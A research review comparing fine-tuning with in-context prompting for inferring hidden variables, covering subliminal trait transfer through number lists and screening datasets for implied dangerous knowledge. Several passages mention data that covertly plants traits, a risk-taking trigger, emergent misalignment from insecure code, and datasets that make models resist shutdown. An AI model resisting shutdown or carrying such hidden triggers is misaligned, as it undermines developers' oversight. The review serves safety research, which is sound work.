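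Reasoning may still help models find hidden variables, despite these results. The two best models in MIR-Bench were o1-mini and o1-preview, early OpenAI models that reason before they answer even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Telling an ordinary model to write out its steps is therefore a poor test of what a model trained to reason can do. The effect of writing out steps probably also depends on the task. A model can work out parity by following a reliable procedure step by step, but finding an unfamiliar function takes a good guess, and writing down a bad one can make the answer worse.

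### What stronger models can do

Treutlein and colleagues had some evidence that GPT-3.5 was too weak. In early experiments that they left out of the paper, prompting worked better on all the tasks with GPT-4. They also reran the City 50337 prompts with GPT-4o, leaving out the multiple-choice questions to save money. Prompting again worked better than it had with GPT-3.5, but still worse than fine-tuning.

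This supports the model-strength explanation, because the model changed while the ban on chain of thought stayed in place. But the researchers never fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the rerun doesn't show whether the gap between the two methods is larger or smaller in that model than in GPT-3.5.

Newer models are much better at finding some hidden rules from a prompt. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication or by adding 5 to every result. The models saw worked examples under the changed rule, then solved a new problem using a chain of thought. The researchers also ran the test with the rule stated in the prompt, for comparison.

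| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | 512 examples and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 81.8% |

The models got about 20% right without examples because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the same answer. With 512 examples, GPT-5 came within 9 percentage points of its score when told the rule, while GPT-4o mini was 30 points below its own. GPT-5 was therefore much better at finding the rule, and it was also somewhat better at applying it.

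Both GPT-5 models were trained to reason, which probably explains part of their lead. But GPT-5 nano leveled off at around 65%, so the strength of the model matters too. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and current leading models may do better.

In these tests, models had to apply a rule, which corresponds to the training task in *Connecting the Dots*. Yan, Ling and colleagues also tried something closer to a reflection question. They asked six models to write the hidden function as code, then ran the code on the new inputs. GPT-4o's code gave the right output 53% of the time with 16 examples and 56% with 1,024, both within about 3 percentage points of its accuracy when it predicted the outputs itself. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers had already removed functions that five reference models, including GPT-4o, always got wrong. Still, the results show that models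 from 2024 could often state a hidden function from examples in a prompt.

Larger models also tend to predict coin flips better. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They showed each model 100 flips, one per message, and had it predict the next flip at various points without writing any reasoning. After t flips with h heads, an ideal reasoner with no initial preference would put the probability of heads at (1 + h)/(2 + t).

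The larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly, but they often exaggerated the bias, giving one side a probability close to 100%. The prompt gave the total numbers of heads and tails each time, so miscounting doesn't explain this. Fine-tuned GPT models exaggerated biases similarly, so the exaggeration may not be specific to fine-tuning. The wording of the question could also be responsible here. The best single prediction for a coin that favors heads is always heads, so a model could be nearly certain to answer "heads" and still represent the bias correctly.

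In another of their tasks, a model read a user's ratings of 50 movies and descriptions of four types of viewer, then had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of one more movie. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably make their predictions more accurate. So a stronger model may identify a hidden variable from its prompt and still not use it well when making predictions.

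Counting items in very long prompts was hard even for leading models from 2025. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with short texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and asked questions like how many there were of each kind. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. When the researchers supplied the label for every text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points, so the main difficulty was combining the information.

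Extra reasoning did not reliably fix this. It helped GPT-5 nano only with prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tended to label the texts one by one until it ran out of tokens, and it gave no answer in 56% of sampled cases. These results are only weak evidence about prompts with 200 short documents, but they suggest that a model would have trouble using as many documents in a prompt as it can use in training.

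### Prompt layout and the choice of tasks

Prompts can also fail because of how they present the evidence. Samanta and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters the same 100 flips in several layouts. With one flip per message, its predictions differed from the ideal reasoner's by an average of 26 percentage points. The error was about 15 points with five or ten flips per message and 18 with all 100 in one message.

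The GPT-3.5 prompts for cities and parity resembled the worst of these layouts, because every document had its own pair of messages. Putting the documents into one message might have helped. But in BayesBench the layout affected larger models less, and the layout seems unlikely to explain a complete failure on two tasks.

Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning can do, which could have widened its lead over prompting even with perfect prompts. Researchers who look for tasks where one method works will tend to find tasks where it works unusually well, so the average gap would probably be smaller on tasks chosen without regard to either method. This can explain why fine-tuning came out ahead, but not why prompting did no better than the baseline on tasks where the prompt contained plenty of evidence.

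No single explanation accounts for all the failures. Lack of evidence is the least convincing explanation, at least for cities, parity and the easier coin questions. Limited computation is a good explanation for parity and a plausible one for cities. GPT-3.5's weakness probably contributed to all the failures, since both GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better than it did with examples in the prompt.

### A fair repeat of the comparison

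No one seems to have repeated the full comparison on current models. DeepMind's *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* left newer reasoning models to future work. The recent tests with coins, functions and arithmetic show what prompting can do, but they don't also fine-tune the same model on the same examples.

A fair repeat would use the same model for both methods and change one thing at a time. A model with open weights would be preferable because researchers could control the training and read the probabilities directly.

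| What changes | Settings | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 10, 100, 200, 1,000 and 5,000, the same ones for both methods | Too little evidence |
| Written reasoning | On and off, for both methods | Too little computation |
| Prompt layout | One message or many, with the documents in several orders | Badly designed prompts |

To test whether the model was too weak, the researchers would repeat the whole experiment on a weaker and a stronger model and compare fine-tuning with prompting within each.

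The questions would have to be the same for both methods and cover the training task, the hidden variable and its uses. For coins and parity, the researchers could compare the scores with a baseline and with an ideal reasoner's scores to show how much of the evidence each method used. They should choose the tasks before seeing results from either method. Neither version of the model should be able to run code, because a short program can count flips or solve the parity equations.

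Both methods would also need a similar amount of tuning. With only 200 documents, fine-tuning would probably take many passes over the data, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the best number of passes varies widely between models. The researchers could choose the number of passes and the prompt layout using one set of hidden variables, then test both methods on another set.

Putting the same data in the prompt as in fine-tuning gets harder as the datasets grow. At roughly 40 tokens per document, the 5,000 or so documents about one city would total about 200,000 tokens, a length at which many of the models in *Oolong* had trouble combining information. If a gap between fine-tuning and prompting appears only at this size, it could be due to the length of the prompt. Smaller datasets would therefore be the most informative, but the 2024 study has no fine-tuning results for them because Treutlein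 and colleagues didn't test how few documents fine-tuning needs.

The key test would be to fine-tune a model on the same 200 parity documents that it gets in its prompt, with written reasoning turned off. If fine-tuning succeeds and prompting fails, the amount of evidence can't explain the difference. If both fail, the original gap between them probably depended on the other 31,800 documents. If prompting fails without written reasoning but succeeds with it, the model lacked computation.

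## Whether the hidden variable is inferred during training or at the moment of the question

A fine-tuned model that identifies City 50337 as Paris could have inferred this during training or when it got the question. Training may have linked the number to Paris, so the model only has to look up the answer. Or training may have stored the distances, and the model recalls some of them when it gets the question and infers the city from them. Because prompting failed, Treutlein and colleagues think the inference happens during training.

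### The argument from prompt failure

The argument takes up only a few sentences of *Connecting the Dots*. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. When the documents are in its prompt, GPT-3.5 can't infer z in a single forward pass.
2. Recalling memorized documents and inferring z from them in a single forward pass is at least as hard.
3. The fine-tuned model therefore doesn't infer z when it answers a question.
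4. It does know z, so it probably inferred z during training.

The starting point holds for Locations, Coins and Parity Learning but fails for the two function tasks. The prompted GPT-3.5 beat its baseline on those two, so the fine-tuned model might have inferred the functions when it was given the question. Memorizing was also easiest in the function tasks. Each input-output pair of a function appeared in training about 13 times in Functions and 45 times in Mixture of Functions, while each distance in Locations appeared about five times.

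The claim about recall is harder to test, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) provides some support. It fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required two of them. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine them in a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance. A model that can't combine two recalled facts in a forward pass seems unlikely to combine dozens of distances. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the model needed the answer from one fact before it could look up the other, whereas it could in principle recall many distances in parallel.

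Recalling distances from training data is also harder than reading them from a prompt, as the argument requires. In a prompt, all the documents are present as text, and the network can compare any of them. To recall the distance from City 50337 to Sydney, a model normally needs a cue that mentions Sydney, and the question "What city is City 50337?" mentions no other city. Before producing its first token, the model would have to supply dozens of cues itself, retrieve a distance for each and combine the results.

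Training doesn't store documents one by one. A model trained on 1,500 flips of a coin doesn't have to recall any of them, because it has learned roughly how often the coin lands heads. When asked about the coin, it could turn this frequency into an answer such as "biased towards heads". That is easier than counting flips in a prompt, so models might do it even though prompting fails.

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could predict distances to cities missing from its training data, so it had learned something more general than a list of distances. It may have learned the concept of Paris, or a rough position on the map that it converts into a name only when asked for it. If it learned a position, the model does most of the inference during training and the rest when it gets the question.

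The argument also applies only to models that answer immediately. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* reports that, on questions that take several steps, training a model to recall facts in a chain of thought worked much better than adding inferences to the training data. Unlike the added inferences, this training also helped on new datasets. A current reasoning model might therefore infer a city from memorized distances when asked, even if GPT-3.5 couldn't.

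### A new name for an old concept

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a mechanism for learning during training. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on examples of a function that has a meaningless name and subtracts 176 from its input. The model can already represent "x − 176" before fine-tuning, since it can discuss that expression when a user writes it out. At first, the function's name activates this representation only by a tiny, random amount, along with countless others. Each update then strengthens whatever improves the model's predictions. A link from the name to "x − 176" improves them for every input, so it keeps growing.

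Once the link is strong, the name in a prompt has much the same effect as the expression itself would. The model can define or invert the function using abilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning only had to build the link. Byrnes doesn't think the name is essential. In Mixture of Functions, where the functions have no names, the format of the prompt could activate the concept instead.

Many small training updates can build a strong link between the name and the right concept because their effects add up. Suppose each of 1,000 updates moves the name's representation 0.01 units towards the right concept and 0.1 units in a random direction. The movement towards the concept totals 10 units, while the random movements mostly cancel out and typically total only about 0.1 × √1,000, or 3.2 units. A model that reads the examples in a prompt does not get this series of updates.

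In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this mechanism. They froze the existing weights of Gemma 3 4B and trained only one new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The training data were 2,100 requests for the kind of answer the new word stood for, such as a single sentence or a deliberately wrong reply, each paired with an answer of that kind.

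Across seven such words, the model's behavior moved on average 92% of the way from its usual answers to those in the training data. The model could also describe what the words meant, and when the researchers replaced each word in the prompt with the model's description, behavior still moved 83% of the way. Nothing else in the network had changed, so its ability to describe the new words must have come from earlier training.

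The experiment also tested prompts with ten examples in place of the trained word. The same small model did far worse this way, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap, and here too the gap depends on the strength of the model. But these concepts are easier than City 50337, because a single example often makes them obvious. The descriptions also varied in how well they worked. For a word that made the model overuse "like", the description moved behavior only 32% of the way.

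Parity Learning fits Byrnes's mechanism less well, because the documents don't all push in a useful direction from the start. A sum of four unknown values is evidence about one of them only to the extent that the model already has some idea of the other three. If the model gives each variable a probability pᵢ of being 1, and treats the variables as independent, then

P(even) − P(odd) = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)(1 − 2p₄).

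If the model assigns probabilities of 55% and 45% to the two possible values of each variable, every factor is 0.1 or −0.1. The training signal for one variable is multiplied by the other three factors, which reduces it to a thousandth of its full size. Repeated variables may have helped GPT-3.5 start learning. A variable that appears twice in a sum cancels out, so some sums may have depended on only one or two values.

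### Predicting a function and defining it

The researchers who ran the city and function experiments agreed that Byrnes's explanation made sense, but pointed out that their models were much more reliable at the training task than at stating the hidden variable or answering questions about it. If training simply links a name to a concept the model can already discuss, a model that predicts a function's outputs well should usually be able to define that function.

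A later analysis compared how well each fine-tuned model predicted a function's outputs for inputs outside the training range with how often it defined that function correctly. The correlation was only about 0.16. One model got 82% of these predictions right for the function 1.75x, but its definitions of the function included 2x, 3.5x and 15.72x. Its predictions matched the true function much better than they matched its own definitions, so it can't have been using those definitions to calculate the outputs.

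The low correlation between predictions and definitions is a problem for the simplest version of Byrnes's mechanism, in which the model uses one link for every purpose. Training might instead connect the name strongly to whatever computes 1.75x and only weakly to whatever describes the function in words. The correlation isn't conclusive, because many of the errors outside the training range looked like noise or calculation mistakes, which would lower it even if predictions and definitions came from the same concept.

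### One vector for every question

Wang and colleagues looked for how fine-tuning changes Gemma 3 12B internally. They used the Locations, Functions and risk trigger tasks, plus one in which the model learns to always choose the risky option or always the safe one. They trained an adapter on one layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage of naval history.

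The researchers compared the additions in every task except the risk trigger and found that they almost always lay along a single line. The adapter could have responded differently to each text, but it had mostly learned to add one fixed vector. The researchers then trained a vector directly, without the adapter. For cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared. The vector worked about as well as the adapter or better in these three tasks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for other behaviors that fine-tuned models can describe, with a single vector reproducing the full behavior in every setting.

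This result is better evidence about timing than the failure of prompting. A directly trained vector is the same for every question, so it can't depend on anything the model works out after reading one. The rest of the network was never trained on the examples, so the vector must contain everything the model has learned about the numbered city. One vector probably couldn't store thousands of distances in a form the original network could retrieve and combine. More likely, training had already reduced them to something the network treats much like a known city.

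The trained vector may not be the model's own representation of that city. Wang and colleagues calculated the vector they expected by subtracting the activations for the code name from those for the real name. The trained vectors pointed in very different directions from these, and training again from another random start gave a different direction again, so many different vectors can apparently have similar effects on the later layers. The tokens closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering" for the model trained to choose safe options, but were meaningless for Tokyo.

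Wang and colleagues didn't test coins, parity or mixtures of functions, so the result covers only some of the tasks. Adapters on every layer had failed at the cities and functions tasks, so the vector explains only the versions of fine-tuning that worked. But a fixed vector can produce conditional behavior. In the task with the risk trigger, adding the same vector every time made the model take risks only when the trigger was present, because later layers responded to the vector differently depending on the rest of the text.

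Byrnes doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for this, and the vector results support that doubt. Gradient descent did the search during training by adjusting the vector until the distances became probable. A model with such a vector doesn't work out Paris from the distances step by step when it answers. The process can fairly be called "inference" in the statistical sense, in which a program that fits a line to data infers the line's slope. The experiments also count as out-of-context reasoning under Evans's definition, which allows for conclusions reached during training. But they are only weak evidence that a model can follow an argument from one hint to the next without writing anything down.

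### Traits passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of training succeeding where prompting fails. In the original experiment, published in 2025, Alex Cloud and others told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy picked up the preference for owls.

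*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that models couldn't identify the trait even when given hundreds or thousands of examples of the same kind of data in a prompt. If a model can't find the trait with the lists in its prompt, it is very unlikely to find it by recalling them during a question about animals. In this case, the prompt failure is a good argument against inference at the moment of the question, but a weaker argument that the student inferred anything from evidence during training.

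van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen it could go the wrong way, and students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants named elephants less often. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from ordinary ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50, it scored 0.53.

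In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with a single vector, as Wang and colleagues did for hidden cities. A system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's own shift after training removed more than half of its preference.

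On this explanation, the vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it generates, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. The student learns to reproduce those changes by acquiring the vector, which also gives it a preference for cats. The explanation also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up a stronger preference for those whose vectors changed the original model's stated preferences more.

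Hadley and Gultepe found that this explanation held in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B only when they had given the teacher its preference by adding a vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the student still picked up the preference, but its activations didn't move along the expected direction, and a vector trained on the same numbers didn't produce the preference.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a skill from a teacher model to a student model that lacked it. They fine-tuned the teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, then trained the student on the teacher's answers to general instructions and its continuations of word lists. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A single trained vector matched the student on ordinary inputs,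 but explained only 11% of the variation on inputs outside the usual range, compared with 29% for the student.

A link to an existing concept can't easily explain this, because the student had no concept of that random network. For this harder task, however, the student had to train on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. When it trained only on the words the teacher had produced, it learned the format of the answers but nothing measurable about the network.

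Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found it with LoRA but not when they trained all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, got the same result and found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student named wolves about 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time when tested without it. The original model named wolves 9% of the time.

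For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues restored most of the effect by switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. The word seems to play the same role as "City 50337" in Byrnes's mechanism. "Qwen" appears in every training example, so training can attach the new behavior to it.

The claim that subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in Pythia-160M, an open research model, by training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Pythia-160M is far smaller than the models in the other studies, so LoRA may still make the effect much easier to produce in large models.

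### Whether a reader could infer the trait

To count as a latent variable, the trait has to generate the numbers, and the numbers together have to imply it. The teacher's system prompt clearly generates them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, in theory, the numbers also imply the prompt. Let s\* be the teacher's system prompt, s any other candidate, x a request for numbers and y the reply. The average loss of the original model with prompt s is

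L(s) = H + D(s\*, s).

H is the unavoidable randomness in the teacher's replies, which doesn't depend on s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies under s\* and those under s, averaged over the requests. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two prompts lead to the same probabilities. Under mild conditions, no two prompts do, so with unlimited data only the true prompt has the lowest loss.

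In practice, the data also contain plenty of evidence about the hidden prompt. On number lists from Qwen 2.5 7B, the average loss was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.523 with none. These figures appear to be averages per token. If so, each token favors the true prompt over no prompt by an average factor of about e^0.113, or 1.12, and 100 tokens favor it by a factor of about 80,000. Distinguishing a prompt about loving cats from one about loving dogs would take more data, since those two prompts probably have more similar effects on the numbers.

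Hu and colleagues then tried to recover the prompt in words. Their method, SALVE, replaces the system prompt with a string of trainable vectors and adjusts them to make the numbers more probable. They then asked the model to state its system prompt, and kept the sentences that lowered the loss. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. They also showed examples of the data to GPT-5.4 mini and told it how well each earlier guess had scored. It never named the animal, and one of its guesses was that the model had instructions to solve number puzzles.

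The trait is a latent variable, but nobody could infer it just by reading the numbers. To use a list as evidence for cats, a reader has to know how probable that list is when this particular model has a prompt about cats, which depends on the model's weights. A copy of the model with the lists in its prompt has the right weights. But it would have to work out in a forward pass how it would have continued each list under many different system prompts, and there is no evidence that models can do this. Training has an advantage because it calculates the probability of the data directly and adjusts the weights to raise it.

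A student may not learn the teacher's trait even when the training data contains evidence of it. Hu and colleagues could recover the trait from some datasets that had no effect on students under the usual training. Some of these students did pick up the trait when the researchers trained only the students' embeddings or added meaningless tokens to the system prompt.

Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number, which a reader could count. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of open models. A reader could notice that a teacher uses 87 unusually often, but would have no way of knowing that this was related to owls.

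It isn't settled whether the link between numbers and traits has any meaning. Hadley and Gultepe argue that it mostly comes from random structure in the weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up both the teacher's trait and similar ones. An entirely arbitrary link wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, though it might if similar traits share part of a vector inside the student.

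City 50337 differs from subliminal traits because anyone with a map could use its distances as evidence of where it is. A program generated the documents, so they didn't depend on any model's quirks, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma could all learn from them to some extent. Subliminal traits transfer much less easily between different models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, when students started from the same model as the teacher, 97% of Pythia students clearly picked up the trait, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. For OLMo students, the figures were 86% and 9.6 points. When one of the pair was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% of students picked up the trait, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. Training an unrelated model on the same documents can therefore help show whether a model has inferred something from their content or has mainly copied the model that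 wrote them.

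## What an in-context test can predict about a trained model

Before training a model on a dataset, a developer may want to know whether the model would learn a fact that the data only implies, for example because the developer has deleted explicit statements of it. *Connecting the Dots* gives the example of dangerous biological knowledge, which a model might still infer from hints in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

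In an in-context test, the developer puts a sample of the documents in the model's prompt and asks about the hidden fact. This measures P(answer | d₁, …, dₖ, q; θ), which the developer uses to predict P(answer | q; θ′).

Unlike an in-context test, questioning a model after training, with none of the documents in its prompt, measures what the model has learned. But by then the developer has paid for the training run, and the model may already have learned the dangerous fact.

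### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a dataset from which the fine-tuned model would learn the fact but the prompted model can't. A false alarm is the reverse. The table classifies some known cases, where a model counts as successful if it clearly beats its baseline.

| | Fine-tuning succeeds | Fine-tuning fails or struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting succeeds | Agreement on success: simple functions | False alarm: reversals of "A is B" |
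| Prompting fails or struggles | Misses: Locations, Coins, Parity Learning | Agreement on difficulty: category holdouts |

The left column comes from GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*, and the right column from Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Two other kinds of data would count as misses: number lists that pass on a love of owls, and old bird names that give a model a 19th-century persona.

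The false alarms in the table are reversals, which test the consequences of stated facts, so none involves a hidden value such as a city. Gemma 3 12B might be an example of one that does, since it failed to learn cities and functions when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with adapters on every layer. But they didn't test it with the documents in its prompt.

A case's cell can also change with the model. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt, so some of the misses might become agreements with a current model.

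We can't estimate from these cases how often an in-context test is wrong. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning can do, and the DeepMind team tested reversals because they already knew that fine-tuning had trouble with them. The three misses and one false alarm in the table therefore don't show that misses are three times as common as false alarms. To measure the error rates, researchers would have to run the in-context test on datasets like those developers actually use, then fine-tune on all of them, including those that passed.

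### A screening example

Even a test that is usually right can leave a lot of risk. Suppose a developer screens 100 datasets, 20 of which would teach the model a hidden fact, and the test flags 8 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The test is right about 78 of the 100 datasets, but it misses 12 of the 20 that would teach the model a hidden fact.

| | Would teach the fact | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
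| Flagged | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 70 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The test gives the right answer for 78 of the 100 datasets. But 12 of the 82 unflagged datasets teach the fact, so the lack of a flag only lowers the probability that a dataset teaches it from 20% to about 15%, which provides little reassurance. A flag is more informative because it raises the probability to 8/18, or about 44%.

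The same calculation works for other base rates if we use odds. With a 20% base rate, the odds that a dataset is dangerous start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A dangerous dataset goes unflagged 60% of the time and a harmless one 87.5% of the time, so the lack of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.875, or about 0.69. If half of all datasets were dangerous, an unflagged one would still have about a 41% chance of being dangerous. If only 2% were, the chance would be 1.4%, mostly because the risk was already low.

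In the original example, the test would have to catch about 96% of the dangerous datasets, instead of 40%, to reduce the risk for an unflagged dataset to 1%. A developer who trained one model on all 82 unflagged datasets would include 12 that teach the fact, and one of those might be enough for the model to learn it.

### Predicting the effects of training by reading the data

No one seems to have measured these error rates for in-context tests of hidden facts. The closest evidence is in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), where people and models read datasets and predicted how training on them would change a model. In an in-context test, the model is instead asked about the hidden fact itself.

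An automated search produced 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but have unexpected effects on a model's behavior. Most contain about 150 prompts and answers, and together they cover eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

In a test on 64 of the datasets, 21 machine learning researchers tried to pick, from eight behaviors, one that the dataset caused. They were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, but this overstates its skill because it named the behavior that the search had targeted in only 57%. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of these datasets caused.

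Three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to pick the targeted behavior for 20% of the datasets in the full collection. Part of the search favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so this figure doesn't estimate the miss rate for ordinary training data. The collection also contains only datasets that have an effect, so it can't be used to measure how often a model would predict an effect where there is none. The study tests predictions about behavior, and a model that does well at these could still fail to find a hidden city.

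### Results that change between checkpoints

The result of an in-context test also depends on which checkpoint, or copy of the model saved during pretraining, the developer tests. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two neighboring checkpoints can differ greatly in how well they generalize, even when their scores on ordinary benchmarks are stable.

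One test put 90 facts about Hitler's life in the prompt of OLMo3-32B, an open model. From about 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onward, the model named him, the hidden variable, around 90% of the time. But its accuracy at using his identity to answer questions about other facts, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned different checkpoints on distances to hidden cities and on outputs of hidden functions. The checkpoints' ability to identify the city or function jumped in a similar way. Fine-tuning on insecure code instead made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced but didn't eliminate the jumps in one of their prompt tests.

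The persona, city and function tests all measure knowledge of a hidden variable, so they are directly relevant to in-context tests. A result from prompting or fine-tuning one checkpoint may not hold for the next, so a developer should run the in-context test on the exact weights that training will start from.

It's less clear whether checkpoints that are better at one of these abilities are also better at the other. The correlations Wen and colleagues report are between datasets within the same kind of prompt test, and they are usually low. Even between two sets of movie reviews, both with swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. So a checkpoint that is good at inferring a persona from its prompt may be no better than others at learning a city from fine-tuning.

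One experiment gives some evidence that prompts can predict the results of training. It used prompt tests to select one checkpoint that generalized well and one that generalized poorly, then gave both the same further training. After training on math, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After more general training, the first was also more robust to attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue (53% compared with 21%). But this experiment compares two versions of a model on the same data, while an in-context test has to evaluate a dataset. It also measures reasoning and safety rather than knowledge of a hidden variable.

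### Predictions from the original model's internals

The original model can help predict the effects of training without answering any questions about the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used its activations to predict where emergent misalignment would appear. They calculated the average activation of the prompts in each of several datasets known to cause it, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. They then measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from each average to each of 822 test questions.

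After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that had been closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from training.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the method would predict the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer for each model. Choosing the best layer can mislead. When Wen and colleagues did so with several measures of a model's complexity, even a random predictor reached an average correlation of about 0.4. But Li and colleagues found their pattern in many layers, so choosing the best one is unlikely to explain most of it.

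Small changes to a question could make the method fail. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a question, distance had almost no correlation with the change in harmfulness. A direction fitted to the activations worked better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it required answers from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so a developer couldn't use it before the first training run.

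When Li and colleagues put eight examples of harmful answers in the prompts of four models, the average correlation was +0.43, compared with −0.745 for the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. This suggests that a prompt containing harmful answers is a poor guide to which questions training will affect. But the prompts didn't contain the insecure code, so the comparison didn't use the same data for both methods. All these results also concern harmful behavior, so they don't show whether distance can predict that a model will learn a hidden fact.

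A simpler measurement can predict how far a new fact will spread into unrelated answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. In one text, people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also mentioned vermilion when asked about the color of polluted water.

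The probability that the original model gave to the keyword, here "vermilion", predicted this effect. The keyword tended to spread to unrelated questions only if that probability was below about 1 in 1,000. The relationship held in three families of models, but it was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in a prompt instead of training on them. Like the work on misalignment, this result is about a side effect of training on a stated fact, not about whether a model will infer an unstated one.

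### Comparing prompts and weights in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to decide whether data should go in a model's prompt or its weights. They score each method by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer Q, measured in bits:

gain = log₂ [P(Q with the data) / P(Q without the data)].

If the documents about City 50337 raise the probability of "Paris" from 1/8 to 1/2, the gain is 2 bits. Chlon and Huang prove that the average gain, from a prompt or from fine-tuning, has three parts:

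average gain = information stored about Q + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the improvement a model can get from learning what answers are generally like, for example that they are city names. Decoding loss is what the model fails to extract from the information it has stored.

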